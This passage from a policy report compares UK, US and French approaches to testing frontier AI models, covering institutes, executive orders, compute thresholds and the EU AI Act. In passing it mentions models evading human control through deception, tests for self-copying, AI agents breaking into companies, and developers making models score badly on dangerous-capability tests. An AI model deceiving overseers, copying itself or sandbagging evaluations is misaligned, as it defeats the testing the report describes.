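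The critics were right about bias but may have worried too much about the institute's other research on society. Well after the change of name, the AI Security Institute published large-scale experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a question about society at least as much as security. Universities and think tanks rarely see a model before its release, which weakens any defence of the new remit based on Clark's argument for leaving bias to them. If the one British body with early access isn't looking for discrimination, outsiders will usually find it only after people have begun using the model.

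The security work has meanwhile grown. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also promised the institute a significant role in shaping international technical standards.

### The promised law on frontier AI

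Sunak had argued in 2023 that Britain should not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In his view, the institute should come first and provide that understanding. The Labour Party disagreed about the timing, and its 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

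Labour won, and in July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, included an intention to place requirements on those developers. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November Kyle said that legislation would follow within a year, and that it would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an independent body at arm's length from ministers. By June 2025 the government had delayed the legislation by at least another year, and Kyle was talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

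By 6 December 2026 Parliament had not passed a law on frontier AI, and ministers seemed unsure what they wanted from one. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later Narayan said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", which did not commit them to any specific action.

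They turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was already considering. The bill is mainly about protecting essential services, such as hospitals, energy and drinking water, and the digital firms that support them. It would require regulated organisations to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation (rules made under an act), after consulting industry.

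Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run tests, and ministers could impose sanctions if it refused. The two accounts are compatible, since one describes what ministers intend and the other what the wording might let them do. If Smith is right, the clause would give the British state its first real power to demand a test of a foundation model. That power would cover only models used in essential services, and much would depend on the secondary legislation.

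Smith complained that ministers had introduced a major power so late that Parliament had very little time to examine it. This is a fair criticism, although the bill did return to the House of Commons on 24 November. Smith also argued that Britain, which has no general-purpose model developer of its own, can't risk deterring foreign ones. He cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. A frontier AI law can't have caused the UK delays, because Britain didn't have one, but a company that resented a compulsory test could also delay or withhold its models there.

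The bill was not yet law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would consider the Commons' changes to it on 7 December.

### What the institute cannot compel

The institute cannot require a company to hand over a model before or after release, to show it the weights or training data, or to allow enough time for proper testing. A company can legally refuse to cooperate. If the institute finds something dangerous, it can tell the company and advise ministers, but it cannot order the company to fix the model or delay its release.

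In his October speech, Narayan compared the present moment to 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. At first there were only four inspectors for thousands of mills. With AI, Britain has recruited the experts before passing the laws. It has more than 100 specialists, but they lack the legal right of entry that the factory inspectors had.

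Narayan had to appeal to the developers because no British law obliged them to do as he asked. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he told them, in remarks published in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

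## How did the United States approach it, and what changed between administrations?

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government can put pressure on them in ways that Britain cannot. From October 2023 to January 2025, it used a Korean War-era law to require them to report on their most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that imposed this requirement on the first day of his second term. But his administration kept the small testing body founded under President Joe Biden, and by the summer of 2026 it was asking companies to show the government their models before release.

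### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, checking whether the models could help with biological or cyber attacks or cause harms to society such as bias. They also promised to publish what each major model could and could not do, share information about risks with governments and each other, and guard unreleased weights against theft.

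The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. A company could choose its own outside experts, and no agency was responsible for checking whether it kept its promises. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on much the same issues came into force. Three years after they made the promises, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still described compulsory testing before release as something that proposed legislation would introduce.

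### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, on subjects from civil rights and privacy to visas for AI specialists. Only a small part dealt with what the order called "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general models that could seriously threaten security. The order's examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, because somebody might remove them.

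A company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it secured them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a model do harm.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an interim threshold that California later put into SB 53. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

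Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The two thresholds fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the training would take several weeks in practice. The government would therefore know about any single site that could train a reportable model in a month or two, even if its owner had not yet announced a model.

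An executive order cannot by itself create new legal duties for companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents mostly use this law to put the government's orders ahead of other customers', but it also lets them collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Critics in Congress and the technology industry objected that Biden was using an emergency law to supervise an ordinary commercial product. The administration had a fair answer, since the act's power to gather information does not depend on a war, and a model that can write cyberattacks concerns national defence. Using the act as a permanent basis for AI policy was harder to justify, and no court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

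Companies had to report the tests they had run, but the duty did not require them to run any or let the government hold back a release, so it was also narrower than the debate about it suggested. In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

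The order gave NIST, the standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Companies would then have to report the results of tests based on those guidelines. It was sensible to have NIST set the method, because a report of "no serious risk found" means little if every company tests in its own way. In July 2024, on the last of the 270 days, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, along with draft advice from its new AI Safety Institute on preventing the misuse of dual-use models.

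### The US AI Safety Institute and its first agreements

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023. Executive Order 14110 never mentions the institute, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* credits the order with its creation. Raimondo's department created the institute inside NIST to do much of the work the order had given that agency. This probably helped the institute survive, because revoking the order did not automatically close it.

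NIST is best known for measurement, including supplying the reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments. It does not regulate AI companies, so it is easier for them to work with, but it cannot require anything of them. Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, as the institute's first director. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for signs of self-copying, became its head of AI safety.

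In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the institute's first testing agreements, agreeing to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements included no provision for informing the public about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers. Google and Meta, for instance, had signed the July 2023 commitments but did not sign these agreements.

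Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and required the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of models' ability to mount cyberattacks. A month later the institute set up a task force called TRAINS so that specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments could work together on tests. NIST's staff knew how to measure software, but much of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens was in those departments.

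### Revocation and a new name

In its 2024 election platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for American dominance in AI.

Kelly left the institute in February. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Much of the work remained, and the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical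 weapons.

Lutnick also gave the centre work that had more to do with competition. It would compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, check the adversaries' models for hidden weaknesses or foreign influence, and oppose foreign regulation of American technology that he considered burdensome. The same statement kept the centre responsible for finding dangers in American companies' products, so it had to combine testing with promotion, which the British government had separated.

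The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerned removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also said the government should be "at the forefront" of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with the centre leading, and called for recruiting top researchers there. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Britain had removed bias from its own institute's remit five months earlier, so both governments narrowed their interest in foundation models to security in 2025.

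Less changed than many people had expected. The centre went on testing models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although Axios had earlier reported that the centre was likely to move from safety to "acceleration".

### The agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of director of the centre after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five leading developers were now giving the US government access to their models. Meta was not among the companies named.

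NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines how the centre tests models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

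NIST expected the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company that learned of a danger could decide for itself how to respond. The agency also described the work as a way for the government to understand international competition in AI. It is unclear how much the renegotiation changed the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In its announcement, NIST said only that the new terms reflected Lutnick's directives and the action plan.

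The announcement came four weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities, and a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models. The administration still did not favor regulation, but it now had an example of a commercial product with obvious military uses.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It begins by praising the administration for "slashing" bureaucratic constraints on developers, then sets up a way for the government to examine their models before release.

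The order gave three departments 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST was only one of several bodies they had to consult, and the order does not mention the centre.

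The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that this was unusual because it put an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, in charge of judging commercial products. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it knows a great deal about hacking, but it may also want to use a dangerous model as well as contain it. Ropes & Gray also warned that foreign developers and their governments might hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

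The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development was likely to be covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order aims to protect American computer systems as well as to test models. It requires CISA to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If a new model is good at finding ways into a power company's network, early access gives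 the company time to close them.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore skip the process and release its model without violating the order.

Ropes & Gray doubted that the process would stay entirely voluntary. Once most large companies take part, customers and courts may come to treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out has to explain why. The government also has other ways to pressure companies to take part, since it is a major customer and had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

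Biden's compute limit was crude but public. The new threshold tests hacking ability directly, which is much closer to the actual danger and would catch a small, efficient model that a compute limit would miss. But because the test is classified, a developer may not know whether its model will qualify without asking. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

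Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collected similar concerns from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. They wanted the threshold to consider biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and a model's ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien argued that it should also cover models that companies build only for their own use. Theo Bearman pointed out that the order gave independent evaluators no apparent role, though government testers alone might not keep up with the number of new models. He also noted that outside testers had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them.

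The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order provided no new money and did not make clear which organisations would do the technical work of benchmarking.

### The centre stops publishing

About a week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) repeated another outlet's story that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. The story cited several unnamed people.

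ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, confirmed part of this. It found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. It did not establish who gave the instruction or the reason for it, so those claims still rest on the anonymous sources from June. It also did not report that the centre had stopped testing.

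There are good reasons to keep some results secret: a detailed account of which model is best at attacking a certain kind of network would help criminals, and companies may share more when they know that a bad result will stay private. But a general summary can leave out that detail, and the British institute regularly publishes such summaries. The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Without published results, hospitals and banks that buy an AI product cannot learn from the government's tests, and outside scientists cannot check whether the centre tested it well.

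### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August the White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework. An official said that the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The announcement came only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

The White House did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it. Two days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc". CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished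 on 10 September.

Some companies had seen the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favoured large companies, since the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows the terms can plan its release around a 30-day review, while a small developer that has never read them may discover too late that investors or customers expect it to take part. An alliance of left-wing and right-wing groups called on the White House to publish the framework.

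Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It was concerned that secret tests might conceal corruption or political manipulation of AI models, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In September, the group reached an agreement with the administration about the documents. The administration later declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

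Protect Democracy has not shown that anyone misused the framework, and secrecy alone does not prove misuse, but outsiders would have no way to find out. The administration has a strong case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the threshold. The case for keeping the rest of the framework secret is much weaker, because the administration could publish who receives a model, how long they keep it and what happens after a worrying result without revealing any test questions.

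### "Super intelligence" and the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which researchers normally use for a hypothetical machine that far exceeds human abilities. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). By mid-October the centre had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In early December Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

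A change in who supervised the centre mattered more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

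Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Britain's institute has also gained from its access to the prime minister, but it still publishes much of its work, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers interfere.

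The centre needed the money. ABC News put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although the United States has far more frontier developers. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director.

### What survived and what did not

The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resembled tasks in Biden's. It judged that the new order broadly continued the federal approach of voluntary tests, partnerships with companies and reliance on agencies' existing powers. It also saw an apparent shift from "safety", including the attempt to give AI systems human values, to "security", such as protection from cyberattacks.

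The same small body at NIST has tested models under voluntary agreements with companies during both the Biden and Trump administrations. Both administrations made it the industry's main contact in government, and neither claimed a general power to license new models. The NSA's classified cyber tests also have a precedent in Biden's 2024 memorandum.

The comparison understates the loss of the reporting duty. Under Biden's order, a company planning a training run above the threshold had to tell the government, whether or not it had agreed to any tests. Companies no longer have to do this under Trump's order. The work on bias and other social harms, the public threshold and the centre's published reports are also gone.

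Even so, officials may know more about the leading models than they did in 2024. Five companies now give the centre access to their models, up from two, and testers can learn more by testing a model without safeguards than by reading its developer's report. The public knows less because it cannot read the centre's recent results or the framework.

In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact. Like the promises of July 2023, the pact has no announced method for checking that companies comply. Such agreements cover only the companies that sign them, so a legal duty to report would matter most for a developer that had signed none.

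## How did France approach it?

When ChatGPT appeared, France had almost no foundation models of its own, and its government worried mainly about depending on American ones. Ministers spent 2023 supporting French developers and trying to keep European law from burdening them. The government did not create an institute for testing advanced models until January 2025, when it assembled one from four existing organisations.

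### A strategy overtaken by ChatGPT

The first phase of the French AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, mainly funded research, but it included some safety work, though not on general models. In July 2018 the government's innovation council chose two "grand challenges" in AI, one of which was how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. According to the Cour des comptes, this challenge funded the Confiance.ai project, which published more than 100 software components for trustworthy AI online for industry. The challenge also funded work on technical standards and the safety of self-driving vehicles. The effort slowed when the people coordinating it left.

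Another programme gave the government an economic reason to care about testing. Through about a dozen "AI challenges", the programme helped ten companies and seven public bodies find AI tools for their problems. These sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously checked whether it was robust enough for the job.

The second phase was meant to spread AI through the economy. In November 2021 the government promised €1.5 billion of state money for it, without first evaluating what the first phase had achieved. Officials consulted scientists widely on a new €73 million research programme, and generative AI still did not emerge as a priority. A year later ChatGPT came out, and French dependence on foreign technology in this field looked "almost complete", in the auditors' words. The government then added generative AI to its priorities, while budget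 cuts reduced the total to €1.055 billion, a third less than it had promised. The Cour des comptes gives the final plan for 2023 to 2025:

| Priority | State money planned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | €687.9 million | 65% |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | €221.0 million | 21% |
| Generative AI | €136.2 million | 13% |
| Adoption by companies | €10.0 million | 1% |

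This phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but it set aside only 1% of its budget for helping companies adopt it. Spending was also slow. By 30 June 2025, the state had committed €830 million but paid out only €289 million. Any investment above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months, and the national coordinator for AI had a staff of little more than one deputy.

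*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle with an introduction by Prime Minister François Bayrou, called France a "champion" of AI. The auditors agreed that French research had risen in the international rankings, but found that training, adoption by companies and the government's own use of AI had lagged.

### The bet on French developers

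France's best-known developer, Mistral AI, owed little to this strategy at first. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in April 2023. By June they had raised €105 million in a round led by an American investment firm. In September they released Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and noted that the version tuned for conversation had no moderation mechanisms.

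By 2025 about ten French organisations were working on generative AI, up from one at the start of 2023. The Cour des comptes gives the strategy some of the credit. This credit seems fair for the extension of Jean Zay, the public supercomputer near Paris, and for the researchers France had trained over many years. But private investors moved faster than the state, and most of the second phase's programmes started too late to have contributed much to the growth in 2023.

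The government could give these companies political support immediately. In the autumn of 2023, French officials were negotiating the EU's AI Act, which would determine what Mistral and its competitors had to do before selling a model in Europe.

### France against binding rules for foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their use, so a program that ranked job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. This made it hard to classify a general model that could do both. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, including testing the models and reducing foreseeable risks.

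By late October negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were moving towards a compromise that would place light duties on most foundation models and heavier ones on the most powerful. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting. About a week later the three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. All three had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier models earlier that month.

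The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a model card for each foundation model, describing what the model can do, its limits and how they tested it. A European body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but governments might introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the code.

France and its allies argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself. The same model can summarise a novel or screen job applicants, and the law already covered screening. They also objected to imposing "un-tested norms" on a technology that was changing every few months. The worry was reasonable in 2023, when even supporters of testing such as Jack Clark admitted that many risks had no reliable tests.

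French ministers were also worried about competition. A large American company can easily pay for lawyers and safety teams, but a company with a few dozen employees can't. In December, President Emmanuel Macron said that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

Opponents in the Parliament and many AI researchers thought the three governments had put the burden on the wrong people. A hospital that buys a chatbot can check how its own staff use it, but it can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. If the developer has no duties, the hospital becomes responsible for flaws it can't see. Regulating use also works badly for the most extreme risks. A criminal who asks a model for help with a pathogen won't follow rules for users, so a law can usefully reach only the developer.

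Critics also questioned whose interests France was defending. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was advising Mistral by 2023 and owned shares in it while he campaigned against strict rules. Thierry Breton, the French politician who was then EU commissioner for the internal market, said Mistral was defending its business rather than the public interest. France's argument could still be right, but Mistral's interest in the outcome makes it harder to know how much of the French position came from concern about innovation in general.

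A rough calculation suggests that the compromise would have spared Mistral's first model. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With N = 7 billion, a developer would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the AI Act's eventual threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta had trained its Llama 2 models, also from 2023, on 2 trillion. France was therefore protecting the models that Mistral hoped to build later. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, did pass the threshold.

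The deal that negotiators reached late on 8 December 2023 contained the binding rules that France had opposed. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and developers of the most powerful models would also have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers who broke the rules could be fined. France won an exemption for open-weight models from some of the documentation duties. French officials kept asking for changes until early February 2024, when all 27 member states approved the text.

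That same month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, including a €15 million investment, and released a large model without publishing its weights. Several members of the European Parliament were angry, because French officials had presented Mistral as a European and open alternative to the American companies. The sum was small and Mistral remained independent, but the deal showed how hard it was for a European developer to do without American money and computers, even after its government had fought for it in Brussels.

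### The AI commission of March 2024

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a commission to advise the government on AI. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, led it from September 2023. Its members included Cédric O; Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral; and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

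The commission delivered its report to Macron in March 2024, with 25 recommendations. It called for about €5 billion a year for five years to pay for training, computing power and investment in French companies. That annual sum was more than ten times the yearly budget of the strategy's second phase. The commission warned against excessive pessimism and optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth.

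The commission wanted France to strengthen its own institutions for overseeing AI and to promote a world organisation that would assess AI systems. But its main fear was that France would miss a technological revolution and grow poorer. It was unlikely to recommend a powerful inspector for AI models because so many of its members were developers of them, although the economists on the commission had their own reasons to put growth first.

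Officials were already working on a modest form of testing. Fabien Le Voyer, head of the AI programme at the research institute Inria, said in Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the institute had been working on evaluation with three other public bodies for more than a year, so the work began around the time of the commission's report.

### From safety to "action" in Paris

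On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and co-chaired it with India. France named it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. It was organised around five themes, which Inria lists as the future of work, innovation, governance, AI for the common good, and trust. The evaluation of advanced models came under trust.

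Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French data centres and other AI projects, about a hundred times the state's budget for the second phase. He also announced a third phase of the national strategy. The government's priorities had changed little since 2023, although it now had much more private money to work with.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

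Many safety researchers were disappointed too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to security risks and the pace of AI progress. The French organisers could reply that most countries have no frontier developers and care more about jobs, access to computers and their own languages than about an AI escaping control. Their agenda attracted more signatures than the Bletchley Declaration, but it gave governments less reason to test the most powerful models.

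As part of the events around the summit, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, organised an exercise at a cybersecurity centre near Paris to bring the AI and security communities together. ANSSI (2025) was pleased with the cooperation between public and private bodies, and counted 57 press articles about it. Such an exercise prepares people to handle attacks involving AI systems but does not measure what a new model can do.

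### INESIA and its four members

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, AI minister Clara Chappaz launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, from its French initials). France could therefore present its own institute at the summit alongside those of its guests. LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory and a member of INESIA, said the institute had three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation.

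Inria explains that INESIA has no legal personality and that its launch created no new entity, so it can't sign contracts or employ anyone in its own right. Its researchers and engineers come from the four member organisations. The government supports it through France 2030, a large public investment plan. Auditors at the Cour des comptes describe this funding as indirect and list INESIA among the projects that share €221 million for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, without giving it a separate figure.

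The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise steer INESIA's work. The SGDSN serves the prime minister and coordinates security policy. The Directorate is the part of the economy ministry that promotes French industry, and it houses the coordinator of the AI strategy. Britain's institute gave up promoting industry when it split from the taskforce's other work, whereas INESIA answers partly to officials whose job is to help French companies grow. This could make its testers reluctant to publish a bad result about a French model, but the SGDSN has no such interest and can counter that reluctance.

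Each member brings skills that the others lack:

- ANSSI, which belongs to the SGDSN, protects government networks and essential services from cyberattacks. Its staff know how attackers break into real systems, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work outside a test.
- Inria is the national research institute for computer science. It leads INESIA's research programme and connects it to university laboratories.
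- LNE has long experience in testing products and in designing measurements that other people can repeat.
- PEReN is a government team of data scientists that helps regulators to examine digital platforms. It has worked with Inria on RegalIA, a project to find out how companies such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers.

PEReN's experience with platform algorithms may be useful for testing foundation models. A platform's algorithm is usually secret, so investigators have to learn how it behaves by sending it many requests and comparing the results. Testers face the same problem with a foundation model when they can't see its weights.

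Le Voyer also stressed that INESIA, unlike the foreign institutes, works within the framework of the AI Act, so its remit covers every kind of AI system that the law regulates, including the narrow programs that banks or employers use. It is supposed to develop tests for legal requirements such as robustness, transparency and cybersecurity. The British and American bodies had no comparable law to help apply, and both had dropped bias from their priorities by the summer of 2025. Le Voyer, by contrast, gave bias as an example of a subject on which several countries could usefully interpret test results together.

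INESIA was quick and cheap to set up because the government didn't need a new law or headquarters and could draw on existing experts. But four organisations with their own budgets and duties have to agree on what to test, and researchers on loan still have careers at their home organisations. In November 2025 the auditors criticised the wider AI strategy's complicated management and recommended a central secretariat to improve coordination between ministries. INESIA's divided structure creates a similar difficulty on a smaller scale.

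### Measuring performance and looking for danger

LNE had been evaluating AI systems for more than 15 years before it joined INESIA. It reports more than 1,500 evaluations of robots and of systems that process language or images. In this type of evaluation, testers define the task precisely, collect examples that represent real use, record the correct answers, and calculate a score that another laboratory could reproduce.

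Speech recognition is a simple case. People first write out exactly what a set of recordings contains. The testers then compare the program's transcript with theirs and calculate the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of words the program replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words spoken. A program that replaces 30 words, leaves out 10 and inserts 10 in a passage of 1,000 words has an error rate of 5%. A buyer can use this figure to compare two products, or to check that one is good enough for a courtroom.

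This approach suits the narrow systems that the AI Act regulates, and since 2021 LNE has offered to certify how companies develop AI. It works less well for testing whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power station, because the model may find a way in that no tester thought of, so there is no complete list of correct answers. Average performance can also be misleading. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, its average looks poor, but an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

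The incentives also differ. A company that wants to sell a speech program has good reason to help it do well in the test, but a developer may prefer its model to do badly in a test for dangerous abilities, because a high score could delay the release. Testers therefore have to work hard to bring out the model's full ability, rather than just run it and record the score.

Frontier testers often use small sets of tasks and change their methods from one model to the next, which makes results hard to compare. LNE could help to correct that, because it is used to estimating the uncertainty of a measurement and checking whether others would get the same result.

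INESIA's first announced project, a public ranking of how well language models work in French, was closer to LNE's tradition. Inria, LNE and several partners, including the AI company Hugging Face, were preparing it around the time of the Paris summit. According to Inria, some of the questions came from the baccalaureate, the examination at the end of French secondary school. Such a ranking is useful to a French company choosing a model, since most benchmarks are in English, but it provides little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

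### What INESIA had produced by December 2026

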